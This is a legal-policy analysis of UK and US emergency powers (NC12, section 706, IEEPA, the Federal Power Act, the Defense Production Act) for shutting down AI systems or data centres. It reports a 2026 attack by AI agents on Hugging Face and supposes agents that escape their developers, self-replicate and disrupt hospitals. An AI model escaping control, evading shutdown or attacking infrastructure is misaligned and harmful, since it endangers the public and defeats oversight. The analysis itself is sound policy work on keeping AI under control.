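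Unlike the Civil Contingencies Act, NC12 makes the cause of the emergency part of the trigger. A minister would need grounds to believe that AI was involved, but would not need to know whose AI it was. That test might have been met in July 2026 when Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not say the models were its own until five days later. If an attack looked like ordinary ransomware, ministers might not be able to use the power until investigators found evidence that AI was involved.

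Subsection 4 would require regulations for operators whose data centres train or run AI systems. Operators would need equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel through which the Secretary of State could reach them. They would also have to take part in regular exercises to check that they could receive a direction and implement it safely. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence before the site could reopen.

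These duties address the complaint by Colgan and colleagues that American proposals specify who may stop a system but neglect how to do it. An exercise might reveal, before an attack, that the backup generators start automatically when someone cuts the mains supply. NC12 would also require the government to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their own powers to help. A council might then ask about shut-off equipment before approving a new data centre.

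Most of the checks apply after the powers are used. Within seven days of a direction, the Secretary of State would have to lay a report before Parliament explaining why it was given, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. If officials used the separate enforcement powers, which include closing premises and turning systems off, they would have to notify the operator in writing and explain its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation.

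### Problems in the drafting

Under NC12, ministers would gain a shutdown power only if regulations conferred one. Because the clause provides that regulations "may" do this, a government that opposed the idea could choose not to make them. Even a willing government would usually have to consult and then win votes in both Houses, as the Bill requires for most regulations made under it. If an incident came before that process was complete, ministers would have to rely on Part 4 or the Civil Contingencies Act.

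The first part of the trigger excludes some of the cases that most worry people who study loss of control. It requires an already compromised "relevant" network, which in the Bill means roughly one belonging to an organisation that the NIS regime regulates. An AI system that had copied itself out of a laboratory and was gathering money and computing power might not have compromised such a network yet, and a system helping someone make a pathogen would not have done so either. The Civil Contingencies Act is more flexible here because it applies to threatened damage, including illness and loss of life.

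The phrase "used or deployed by a data centre" causes more trouble. In ordinary language, a data centre's tenants and their customers deploy AI systems, not the data centre itself. NC12 defines "used or deployed" to mean made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to those who provide and operate essential services. A model that a developer is still testing is available to neither group. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and on its own it would probably have fallen outside the definition. The same phrase appears in the trigger, so such a model alone would not create an "AI security or operational emergency", and the minister could not close the whole data centre instead.

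NC12 also sets few limits on its use. Although its title includes "last-resort", nothing in it requires ministers to try or even consider other measures first. It has no expiry rule and no explicit proportionality test. A court would still apply human rights law and the general rules of judicial review, but Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act sets out its limits much more fully. Emergency regulations under Part 2 also lapse unless both Houses approve them, whereas under NC12 the Houses would receive a report and hold a debate while the shutdown continued.

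The enforcement provisions do not fully cover the shutdown power. The offence is breaching the requirements in subsection 4, which concern equipment, channels, exercises and reopening. An operator that met these requirements but refused to obey a shutdown direction might not have committed the offence, unless the regulations included a further duty to obey. The notice and the High Court application apply only to enforcement action, so an operator that obeyed a direction promptly would have no clear route to compensation under NC12, while one that officials had to force might have one. Tenants have no route at all, even though a shutdown could cost them more than it costs the landlord.

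Backbench amendments often have flaws like these. Their usual purpose is to make ministers respond, and if ministers accept the principle, government lawyers rewrite the text. But the lack of limits is more serious than a drafting error, because it affects how far anyone should trust a future minister with the power.

### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated the amendments on 16 June 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel began his speech by saying that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market and that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. The Commons did not add NC12 to the Bill. Amendments without government support had little chance. For example, a proposed digital sovereignty strategy lost by 77 votes to 255, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security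 and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

By 21 August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had tabled a revised version in the Lords. It would bind "AI providers" as well as data centre operators, so a company offering a widely used model would need its own shut-off equipment, secure channel and exercises. The maximum penalty for ignoring these duties would be two years in prison, compared with three months for breaking emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act.

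The revised clause also drops the odd idea of a data centre deploying AI. An emergency could now involve any AI system "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale", which would include an unreleased model. But the power to stop an individual AI system still covers only systems deployed on a substantial scale. If an unreleased model caused the emergency, the minister could apparently order the whole data centre to close but could not use the same power to order the shutdown of that model alone, which would be the more proportionate step.

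Renumbering introduced another mistake. The duty to give notice refers to the subsection on penalties instead of the one on enforcement powers, and the High Court's role depends on a reference with a similar error. A court might well read the clause as its drafters intended, but notice and the High Court's role are the operator's main protections, and an operator should not need a judge to correct the references before it can rely on them.

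Kidron also proposed "red lines" for AI products that count as relevant digital services. These products would have to be shown to be incapable of actions such as evading human oversight or shutdown, replicating themselves in a way that puts data at risk, or conducting sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would have to approve each product before anyone in Britain could use it. This is a licensing system, not an emergency power, though it would reduce the need for a shutdown if it worked. However, proving that a general-purpose model cannot do something is far harder than showing that it can, and a strict reading of the requirement might keep most capable models off the British market.

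Another of Kidron's amendments would let Ofcom regulate a data centre below the size threshold if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or society. Ofcom would look especially at the site's customers and its connections to essential services. This would help protect small sites that hospitals rely on, but it would do less to find a small site that hosts a dangerous system, because such a site may have no important customers.

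### Can one country switch AI off?

By September, peers were publicly calling for emergency powers, and critics were asking how much a British kill switch could achieve. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had made a related point in June, when she told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market and that the US government had just withdrawn foreign nationals' access to an Anthropic model.

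The government's objection that it cannot simply turn AI off is correct for AI in general, because many of the models people use in Britain run on computers abroad and nobody can recall an open-weight model. But neither NC12 nor its Lords version requires that. They would let a minister stop a particular system or close a particular site, and some of those sites are in Britain. The Lords version would reach somewhat further, because its definition of an AI provider does not depend on where the provider's computers are. A minister could order a foreign company with many British customers to stop serving them, and the company would have commercial reasons to comply.

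Closing a data centre could do as much damage as the AI system it was meant to stop. The minister who introduced the Bill in the Lords told peers that data centres hold everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. Supporters can answer that NC12 lets ministers stop one AI system without closing the data centre, and that exercises would show which services depended on the site. That answer would be stronger if the clause required ministers to try the narrower measure first, or at least to explain why they had not.

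People other than ministers could also misuse the power. In the June debate, several MPs worried about a different kind of kill switch, in equipment from China. The chair of the parliamentary committee on national security strategy described how Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of imported buses could be disabled remotely. NC12 would require data centre operators to install shut-off equipment and set up a channel through which the government could order its use. An attacker who took over both might shut down several large sites at once. The risk depends on the design. A system that requires someone on site to verify the order and turn off the power by hand would be much safer than a remote switch, though slower.

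Misuse by ministers is harder to prevent through the design of the law. A government in a dispute with an AI company could use the threat of a shutdown as leverage, and officials could interpret "significant degradation" of national security broadly. Judges could review whether ministers had reasonable grounds, but courts generally give ministers wide latitude on national security. A rule that ended each shutdown after a few days unless Parliament approved it would address much of this concern without slowing the first response.

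Cost seems the least serious objection for the largest sites, which already spend heavily on backup power and security, but it matters more for smaller operators. Ministers have repeatedly defended the Bill's thresholds as a way to avoid burdening them, and NC12 uses the Bill's definition of a data centre. If the requirements were expensive enough, companies might build elsewhere, and Britain would lose the jurisdiction that Sobel's argument relies on.

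Ministers' statements to Parliament give little support to reading the government's refusal as a claim that they already had enough power. The minister who opened the Lords debate said that the government had "no emergency power within the NIS regulations" for an incident that threatened national security, and presented Part 4 as the remedy. That statement did not cover the Civil Contingencies Act or telecoms law. By the autumn, ministers were saying that the Bill itself might need strengthening against loss of control. In a written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told MPs that the government was considering how to do this.

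### The government's own clause

Narayan's statement was mostly about understanding AI incidents. Narayan raised three possibilities for the Bill: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and ensuring that investigators could properly understand what had gone wrong. Officials were also "developing our plans" with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan called these the first steps, so Britain apparently had no finished plan for such an incident in October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack.

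The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Narayan promised to use every available power and to legislate wherever necessary, and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. The pledges contained no power to make developers follow that advice. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough.

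A week later the government tabled its amendment, which concerns the loss of oversight or control of AI agents. It is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers will fill in the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Like NC12, the clause does little without regulations. Much of its value will depend on which incidents count, how quickly companies must answer, and what happens if they refuse, and Parliament has not yet seen those choices.

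The clause covers a wider range of parties than NC12. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. This is a fair concern, especially when so much depends on later regulations. But a clause limited to the UK would exclude most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to Narayan's statement, ministers had been working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" for the AI Security Institute to new models before release. A legal right to inspect could make the government less dependent on their goodwill, at least for companies with staff or customers in Britain.

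An investigation power fits the government's view of the problem. If ministers doubt that they can switch a system off, it makes sense to first seek information about where it is running and how it escaped. Investigation also carries less risk to hospitals and other dependent services, because an inspector's mistake would not shut anything down. Its weakness is timing, since learning from an incident helps with the next one, but a government facing a fast-moving system may need to act before it understands what happened.

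The four powers compare roughly as follows.

| | Part 4 directions | NC12 | Lords version of NC12 | Government's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Threats to national security | Catastrophic risk from a network compromise involving AI | The same, with a looser link to data centres | Loss of oversight or control of AI agents |
| Who has duties | Regulators and regulated organisations | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers | AI companies, including foreign ones |
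| What ministers gain | Orders to take specific steps | Shutdown of a site or AI system | Shutdown of a site or widely deployed AI system | Inspection and testing |
| New regulations needed first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Lords agreed to the government's clause on 26 October. Because the clause changed the Bill that the Commons had passed, MPs still had to accept it before the Bill could receive Royal Assent and become law.

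### The test incident under NC12 and the government's clause

Suppose both clauses were law and ministers had already made the necessary regulations when the agents in the test incident began disrupting hospitals and payments.

NC12 would give officials little help in finding out what was running, because its incident reporting is a condition for reopening after a shutdown. The government's clause would suit this first task much better if the regulations let officials demand answers within hours. They could then ask the developer what the agents could do, which accounts they used, and whether the same system was running elsewhere. If the regulations gave companies several weeks to respond, officials would have to rely on the operator's 24-hour notification under the rest of the Bill and on whatever the tenant chose to tell them.

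For isolation, the hospitals would satisfy the first part of NC12's trigger, because health is a regulated sector. The payment network might not, since banking is outside the NIS regulations, but one compromised system is enough. Large-scale disruption of hospitals would clearly count as a catastrophic risk. It is uncertain whether the agents were "used or deployed by a data centre". If they ran on a chatbot model that millions of people use, the minister could argue that the system was available to a substantial number of people. If one tenant had built them for its own use, that argument would be weak, and ministers would do better to use Part 4 to direct the operator to disconnect that tenant's machines.

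Under NC12, the power to close the site would also depend on whether the agents fit the definition of emergency, which is the same for both measures. If they do, the minister could order closure, and the operator would have equipment and a rehearsed procedure ready. NC12 may make the most difference here, because existing law already lets ministers close a building in a grave enough emergency but does not require anyone to practise. The government's clause would help with closure only by giving the minister better evidence that it was necessary.

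In variant A, the agents run in another country. NC12 would not reach the foreign data centre in practice, but the Lords version could support an order to a foreign provider to stop serving British users. That order would work only if the provider still controlled the system. The government's clause would let officials question the foreign developer, but cooperation with that country's authorities would matter more. Telecompaper reports that the government also planned to restrict international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. If the data centre were in Singapore or the Gulf, officials might need another legal route to send the details to the only government able to close it.

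In Variant B, neither clause could stop the harm, because the copies of the open-weight model do not depend on a data centre or on the developer. Inspectors could still ask the developer how the model behaves and which of its weaknesses defenders might exploit. Part 4 might then be the most useful part of the Bill, because a minister could direct hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems or install a fix while the copies kept running.

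## United States: emergency control of communications, foreign transactions and electricity

Congress has put emergency powers into many separate statutes, each with its own trigger, rather than into a general emergencies statute like Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. Three of these powers look relevant to an AI crisis. They allow the government to close communications facilities, block dealings with foreigners and control electricity supply. Officials applied the electricity power to data centres more than a dozen times in 2026.

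### How a national emergency begins and ends

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The proclamation has legal effect only if the president specifies which statutory powers officials will use, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The Act does not define "national emergency", and presidents have interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over long-standing trade deficits and inadequate energy production. It would be much easier to justify declaring an emergency over an AI system that was disabling hospitals.

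Declaring a national emergency unlocks powers in 137 statutory provisions, on subjects from agriculture to military deployment, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). Goitein warns that presidents could abuse some of these powers, including those to shut down communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. Presidents have relied heavily on one statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the first 71 emergencies under the 1976 Act. This may be changing, since Lawfare found a marked increase in emergency orders based on other statutes during Trump's second term.

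A declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress can end it sooner, but only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such resolutions to bind the executive, and Congress rewrote the rule two years later. In 2019 both Houses voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and the emergency continued. An American emergency can continue until two-thirds of each House vote to override the president, whereas British emergency regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them.

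### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) is the closest thing in federal law to a power to switch off a network. It treats radio and wire communications differently.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency" (or the president must be acting to preserve US neutrality) | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
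| What the president may close | Any radio station; any device that emits radio waves in a set range and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| When the power ends | No fixed limit in the section | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress resolves |

Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the Second World War. According to a report to Congress, the president had been able to take over both wire and radio systems in the First World War, but this authority was no longer in force. The new power covered war or the threat of war, and Congress has never extended it to other emergencies.

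Whether a data centre is a "facility for wire communication" depends on a definition that Congress wrote for telephones and telegraphs. The *Communications Act of 1934* defines wire communication as the transmission of signals "of all kinds" by wire or cable, and the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". These include the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications, which fairly describes what a router does, so a building where internet providers connect their networks would probably qualify. A hall full of AI chips fits the definition less easily, because its purpose is computing and the transmission is incidental to that. A court might let the president close the site's network equipment but not its servers, which would still cut the site off from the internet.

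The radio power fits AI infrastructure less well. Bullock and colleagues suggest that "device" could technically cover most of the computers used for AI, since computers emit radiation in the right range and some AI systems can help with navigation. They doubt that courts would agree, and they note that some data centres may fall outside the definition because they send data through optical fibre. The argument seems weak even apart from the fibre, because Congress added the language about navigational aids in 1951 to cover radio equipment that might guide an enemy, and a server's stray emissions cannot guide an aircraft five miles away. The radio power could still be useful against a satellite dish or mobile mast that gave a disconnected site another route to the internet.

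The president can use the radio power in any national emergency, but it barely covers data centres. The wire power covers them better but requires at least a threat of war, and an AI system that has escaped from an American company is not one. A president might proclaim a threat of war anyway in the first days, if the attacker was unknown and officials suspected a hostile state. The models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's, so a proclamation that blamed a foreign enemy would have been wrong and could have started a real confrontation.

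The section's safeguards are old and uneven. Congress can end the wire power by a resolution without the president's signature, but the 1983 ruling makes it doubtful that such a resolution would be valid. The section entitles owners to compensation if the government uses or controls their facilities, but it provides none if the president only closes the facilities. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence for individuals, normally a year in prison, might deter its executives more.

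There are very few precedents. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), by a telecommunications lawyer, describes the section as rarely if ever invoked. The notes in the U.S. Code list an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, although Bullock and colleagues say that nobody has ever used the radio power. No president appears to have used either power against computers.

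Scholars disagree about whether section 706 lets the president shut down the internet. West argues that most writers have concluded too hastily that it does, and that existing law is inadequate for isolating or shutting down computers in a cyber emergency. Opderbeck argues in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has broad authority over the internet, the president's emergency powers over communications may extend there too. Supporters of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, may therefore have strengthened the shutdown power that many of them feared. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's net neutrality rules in January 2025, which weakens this argument for a broad reading, but the president's power to close wire facilities does not depend on FCC rules.

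### The 2010 "kill switch" bill

Congress had a chance to replace this guesswork with a modern power. A 2009 bill from Senator Rockefeller, which critics called an internet "kill switch", never left committee. On 10 June 2010, Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced *S. 3480*, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take emergency measures.

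Lieberman dismissed the kill-switch charge as alarmist. In a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he said that section 706 arguably already let the president take over or shut down much of the country's communications in response to an attack. The committee added in *Myth vs. Reality* that the bill would make a president "far less likely" to use this older power. The committee gave the best argument for the bill in its December report, which Opderbeck quotes. It thought section 706 let a president shut down a whole network, but was unsure whether the section also allowed smaller steps, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic or telling an electricity company to protect its own systems. An official facing the test incident would have the same problem, since the existing power is better suited to closing a site than to isolating one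 system inside it.

The trade association CCIA reasonably replied that the bill did nothing to limit section 706, so the president would have gained a new, narrower power and kept the old, broad one. The Internet Governance Project's *"Kill switch" bill ramifications for the DNS root zone* (2010) reports that civil liberties groups were concerned instead that the bill did not make clear exactly what a new national cybersecurity centre could do. The sponsors amended the bill in response to criticism, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2010), which had pressed for changes, told them on 24 June that the new text improved it "in several respects".

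The committee approved the bill on a voice vote that month, but it did not formally report it to the full Senate until 15 December. That Congress ended less than three weeks later without passing it. On 28 January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off internet access across the country during mass protests. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011), a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how the shutdown shaped the American debate. The sponsors returned in February with a version that expressly denied the president any authority to shut down the internet. By 2012, as Opderbeck recounts, their latest bill had no express emergency power, and section 706 remained unchanged.

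Supporters of new powers had also damaged their own case by exaggerating. *Not Like an Egyptian* examines a popular example, the Slammer worm that got into an Ohio nuclear plant in 2003. The plant had been offline for nearly a year, the monitoring system that failed had an analogue backup, and nobody traced a power cut to the worm. The episode is better evidence of how fast a worm can spread. Three minutes after Slammer infected its first machine, infections were doubling every 8.5 seconds, so a power that began with a presidential proclamation would have been useless against its initial spread.

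### Blocking foreign transactions

IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

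These conditions make IEEPA poorly suited to a wholly domestic incident. If an American firm's agents run on American servers and attack American hospitals, the threat does not come from abroad. The foreign-interest requirement is easier to meet, because a data centre might have a foreign shareholder or rent space to a foreign bank, but the president must meet both requirements. If the agents had routed their commands through foreign servers, government lawyers might argue that the threat came substantially from abroad. Courts usually defer to presidents on whether a threat exists, so this argument could succeed for a while, but it would be a technicality used to justify closing an American company's data centre.

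The statute works better when the customer is foreign. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyber attacks from abroad, and in 2023 President Biden relied on it for part of an executive order on AI. Bullock and colleagues describe the rule that the Commerce Department proposed as a result. It would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report transactions that might let those customers train powerful models for malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the proposal still shows how officials could use IEEPA to find out which foreign customers are renting computing power.

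Congress also exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA, which has helped to block an emergency order against an app. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. That September a judge in California blocked the WeChat restrictions, finding that they raised serious free speech questions because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. A week later a judge in Washington blocked the ban on TikTok downloads, finding that it probably violated the IEEPA exemptions. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a new statute to force a sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

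A foreign chatbot would have a similar defence, because it sends people text and pictures. Bullock and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the exemption would cover sending model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, overseas. The case for exempting an agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers is much weaker, because it is sending commands to machines rather than information for people to read. The exemption would therefore obstruct a general ban on a foreign AI service more than an order aimed at a particular attack.

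In February 2026 the Supreme Court made broad readings of IEEPA harder to defend. It held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The majority noted that the statute lists many specific actions but never mentions tariffs or duties. Three of the six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. They wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the part of the opinion on the major questions doctrine does not bind lower courts.

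The ruling does little to protect a foreign AI company from an order that bars Americans from dealing with it, because IEEPA expressly lets presidents "prohibit" transactions, and they have done so for decades. The ruling matters more for new uses of old laws, such as closing a data centre as a wire facility under section 706. The Roberts opinion treated a lack of historical precedent, together with the breadth of the claimed power, as a warning sign, and applying section 706 to AI would raise both concerns. The government's one good answer would be that an order to close a data centre is not a tax. The three justices thought their doctrine applied with particular force to tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

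The case also shows how slowly courts can correct an emergency measure. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers can claim refunds after a year, but a data centre closed for that long might have no customers left.

### Taking data centres off the grid

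Electricity law is the one area where American officials already give emergency orders that affect data centres. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can act without a presidential declaration. The Secretary must first determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of equipment to generate or transmit it, or other causes. The Secretary may then order whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity will "best meet the emergency".

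On 24 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern threatened Texas, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this power in a new way. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) let ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, tell data centres and other large customers to switch on their backup generators. Wright estimated that the country had tens of gigawatts of backup generation, largely unused. ERCOT requested the order and received it the same day.

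The order had sensible limits. ERCOT could use it only as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid alert, when operators start cutting customers off. It exempted generators serving a critical need, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centres and defence sites. ERCOT had to report within a day which generators it had called on, and the order expired after three days. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) described the approach as novel and noted the pollution that diesel generators could cause.

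Such orders quickly became routine. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists thirteen new ones between January and October, along with four extensions. They covered Texas, the Carolinas, the central states and the territory of the grid operator PJM, which includes the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. Utility Dive, in *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026), interpreted the May order as letting PJM cut power to data centres that had backup generation.

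The same list shows that an expiry date can do little to limit an emergency order if officials can renew it. The owners of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it in May 2025. The department has issued repeated emergency orders to keep the plant available, and the latest runs until February 2027.

Texas has gone further by building disconnection into the terms on which new data centres join the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), known as Senate Bill 6, has two main provisions for emergencies:

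- Customers that request a new or expanded connection for a site above 75 megawatts must disclose any substantial backup generation. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order those customers to run their generators or reduce their use of the grid.
- For most large sites connected after 2025, the utility must have a procedure for cutting the site's power when the grid is short, and must install any necessary equipment before it connects the site.

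The second provision resembles Britain's proposed NC12, which would also require shut-off equipment in advance. Texas lawmakers passed their version to prevent blackouts, and Utility Dive reported that large non-critical customers must now accept these cuts. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt. The law also creates a voluntary scheme that pays large customers to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice.

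These rules show that a legislature can require data centres to be ready for disconnection, and that officials can issue orders affecting them within hours. But the rules are meant to protect the grid, which recovers as soon as a data centre stops drawing power from it, even if every computer inside keeps running on diesel. Stopping the computers would require cutting the mains supply and also keeping the generators off. Section 202(c) gives the Secretary no obvious power to keep them off, because it concerns producing and delivering electricity. An order to deliver scarce power to some customers might mean withholding it from others, but that is different from forbidding a company to run its own generator.

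An AI incident could meet the electricity triggers if it caused an electricity problem. Agents that disabled power stations would create a shortage. An AI system that suddenly used far more computing power might create the "sudden increase" in demand that section 202(c) mentions, at least if the site was very large. An incident in which hospitals lost their records would cause neither. In context, the phrase "other causes" seems to mean other causes of an electricity emergency, and after *Learning Resources* a court would probably be wary of reading it more broadly.

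Section 215A of the same Act is more relevant. It lets the Secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid from a malicious electronic attack, once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. Each order lasts up to 15 days. This power would plausibly cover AI agents attacking power companies, although lawyers could dispute whether an agent pursuing a badly specified goal is "malicious". It would not cover agents that attacked only hospitals and banks.

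### The test incident under the three powers

Suppose the data centre in the test incident, its tenant and the model's developer are all American. The president could declare a national emergency within hours, but the declaration would make surprisingly few powers available.

Officials would struggle even to find out what software was running. Section 706 does not let them demand information, and the electricity rules would give them information about generators, not software. IEEPA lets the president demand records of the transactions it covers, so it could help if the tenant were foreign. For an American tenant, officials would need another law, such as the Defense Production Act.

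The president's power to isolate the system would also depend on the tenant's nationality. If a foreign company had rented the servers, and the threat came substantially from abroad, the president could use IEEPA to forbid the data centre to serve that tenant. The order would not affect the hospitals and banks that use the same building. The president could not use IEEPA to give the same order about an American tenant, even if its agents were doing identical damage.

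To close the site, the president could proclaim a threat of war and treat the building as a wire facility. Both steps would be open to challenge, and the first would itself be alarming. The electricity powers would apply only if the agents also caused a power shortage. Even then, the site would probably switch to its generators and the attack would continue. This supports the Brown University white paper's pessimistic assessment of stopping an escaped system by cutting its electricity.

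IEEPA fits variant A, in which the system runs abroad, much better because both the threat and the property are foreign. The president could bar Americans from selling chips, software or cloud services to the site's operator and freeze the operator's assets in the United States. These measures would work slowly against a foreign operator, but they could work very quickly if an American cloud company ran the data centre, because the president could order that company to stop serving the customer.

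In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines. Section 706 covers facilities, and a president cannot sensibly close a hundred thousand homes and offices as wire stations. IEEPA might reach a foreign developer that had published the model, but people would already have their copies, and the exemption for informational materials would be hardest to overcome for a ban on downloading published weights. Cutting electricity would mean blacking out whole neighbourhoods to stop computers that nobody had located, and some of them would be laptops that could keep running on batteries.

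## United States: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 probably gives federal officials a way to ask an American company what its AI agents are doing, which the powers over communications, foreign transactions and electricity do not clearly provide. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the president could make private industry supply what the country needed for its defence, and presidents have since used it for vaccines, minerals and gas pipelines. Two administrations have also turned to it for AI, first to collect information from developers and later to threaten one of them. In both cases the government wanted a company to provide something. In the test incident the government would also need a company to stop doing something, which the Act much less clearly allows.

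### What the Act allows

The president can use most of the Act without declaring an emergency. The main condition is that a measure serves the "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly widened. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the 1992 definition covered military and energy programmes, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Defending hospitals and payment networks from a cyber attack would plausibly count as national defense today, even if the attack came from an American company's software.

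Title I contains the Act's powers to compel companies. The president can require a company to put defence contracts ahead of its other work, and to accept such contracts if it can perform them. Officials use this priority power regularly, including for software. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government used allocation in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

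Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Title VII lets the president obtain information from "any person" if it is needed to administer or enforce the Act. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, and officials must keep most of what they collect confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title VII also allows voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives the government can call into temporary service.

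The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government can therefore demand priority access to a cloud company's servers but cannot use the Act to seize them, whereas British ministers could do so under emergency regulations.

### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used Title VII to make developers of large models report on their training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

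Critics thought Biden had stretched the Act too far. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that nobody had proved AI was vital to national defence. It cited an unclaimed prize for an AI model that could win gold at the Math Olympiad as evidence that dangerous systems were far off. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, which weakens this part of the argument. The group also worried that a president could use a vague definition of national defence to control almost any industry, a concern that applies more strongly to Title I.

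The 2023 order is a useful but incomplete precedent for an emergency. Officials used it to collect planned reports from a few developers. In the test incident, they would want to know within hours what was running in one building, and would have to ask the data centre operator and its tenants as well as developers.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act much more forcefully. Anthropic had a contract worth $200 million, according to the American Security Project, and the terms barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.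 Officials said they might declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act to use its software anyway if it refused, as Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported.

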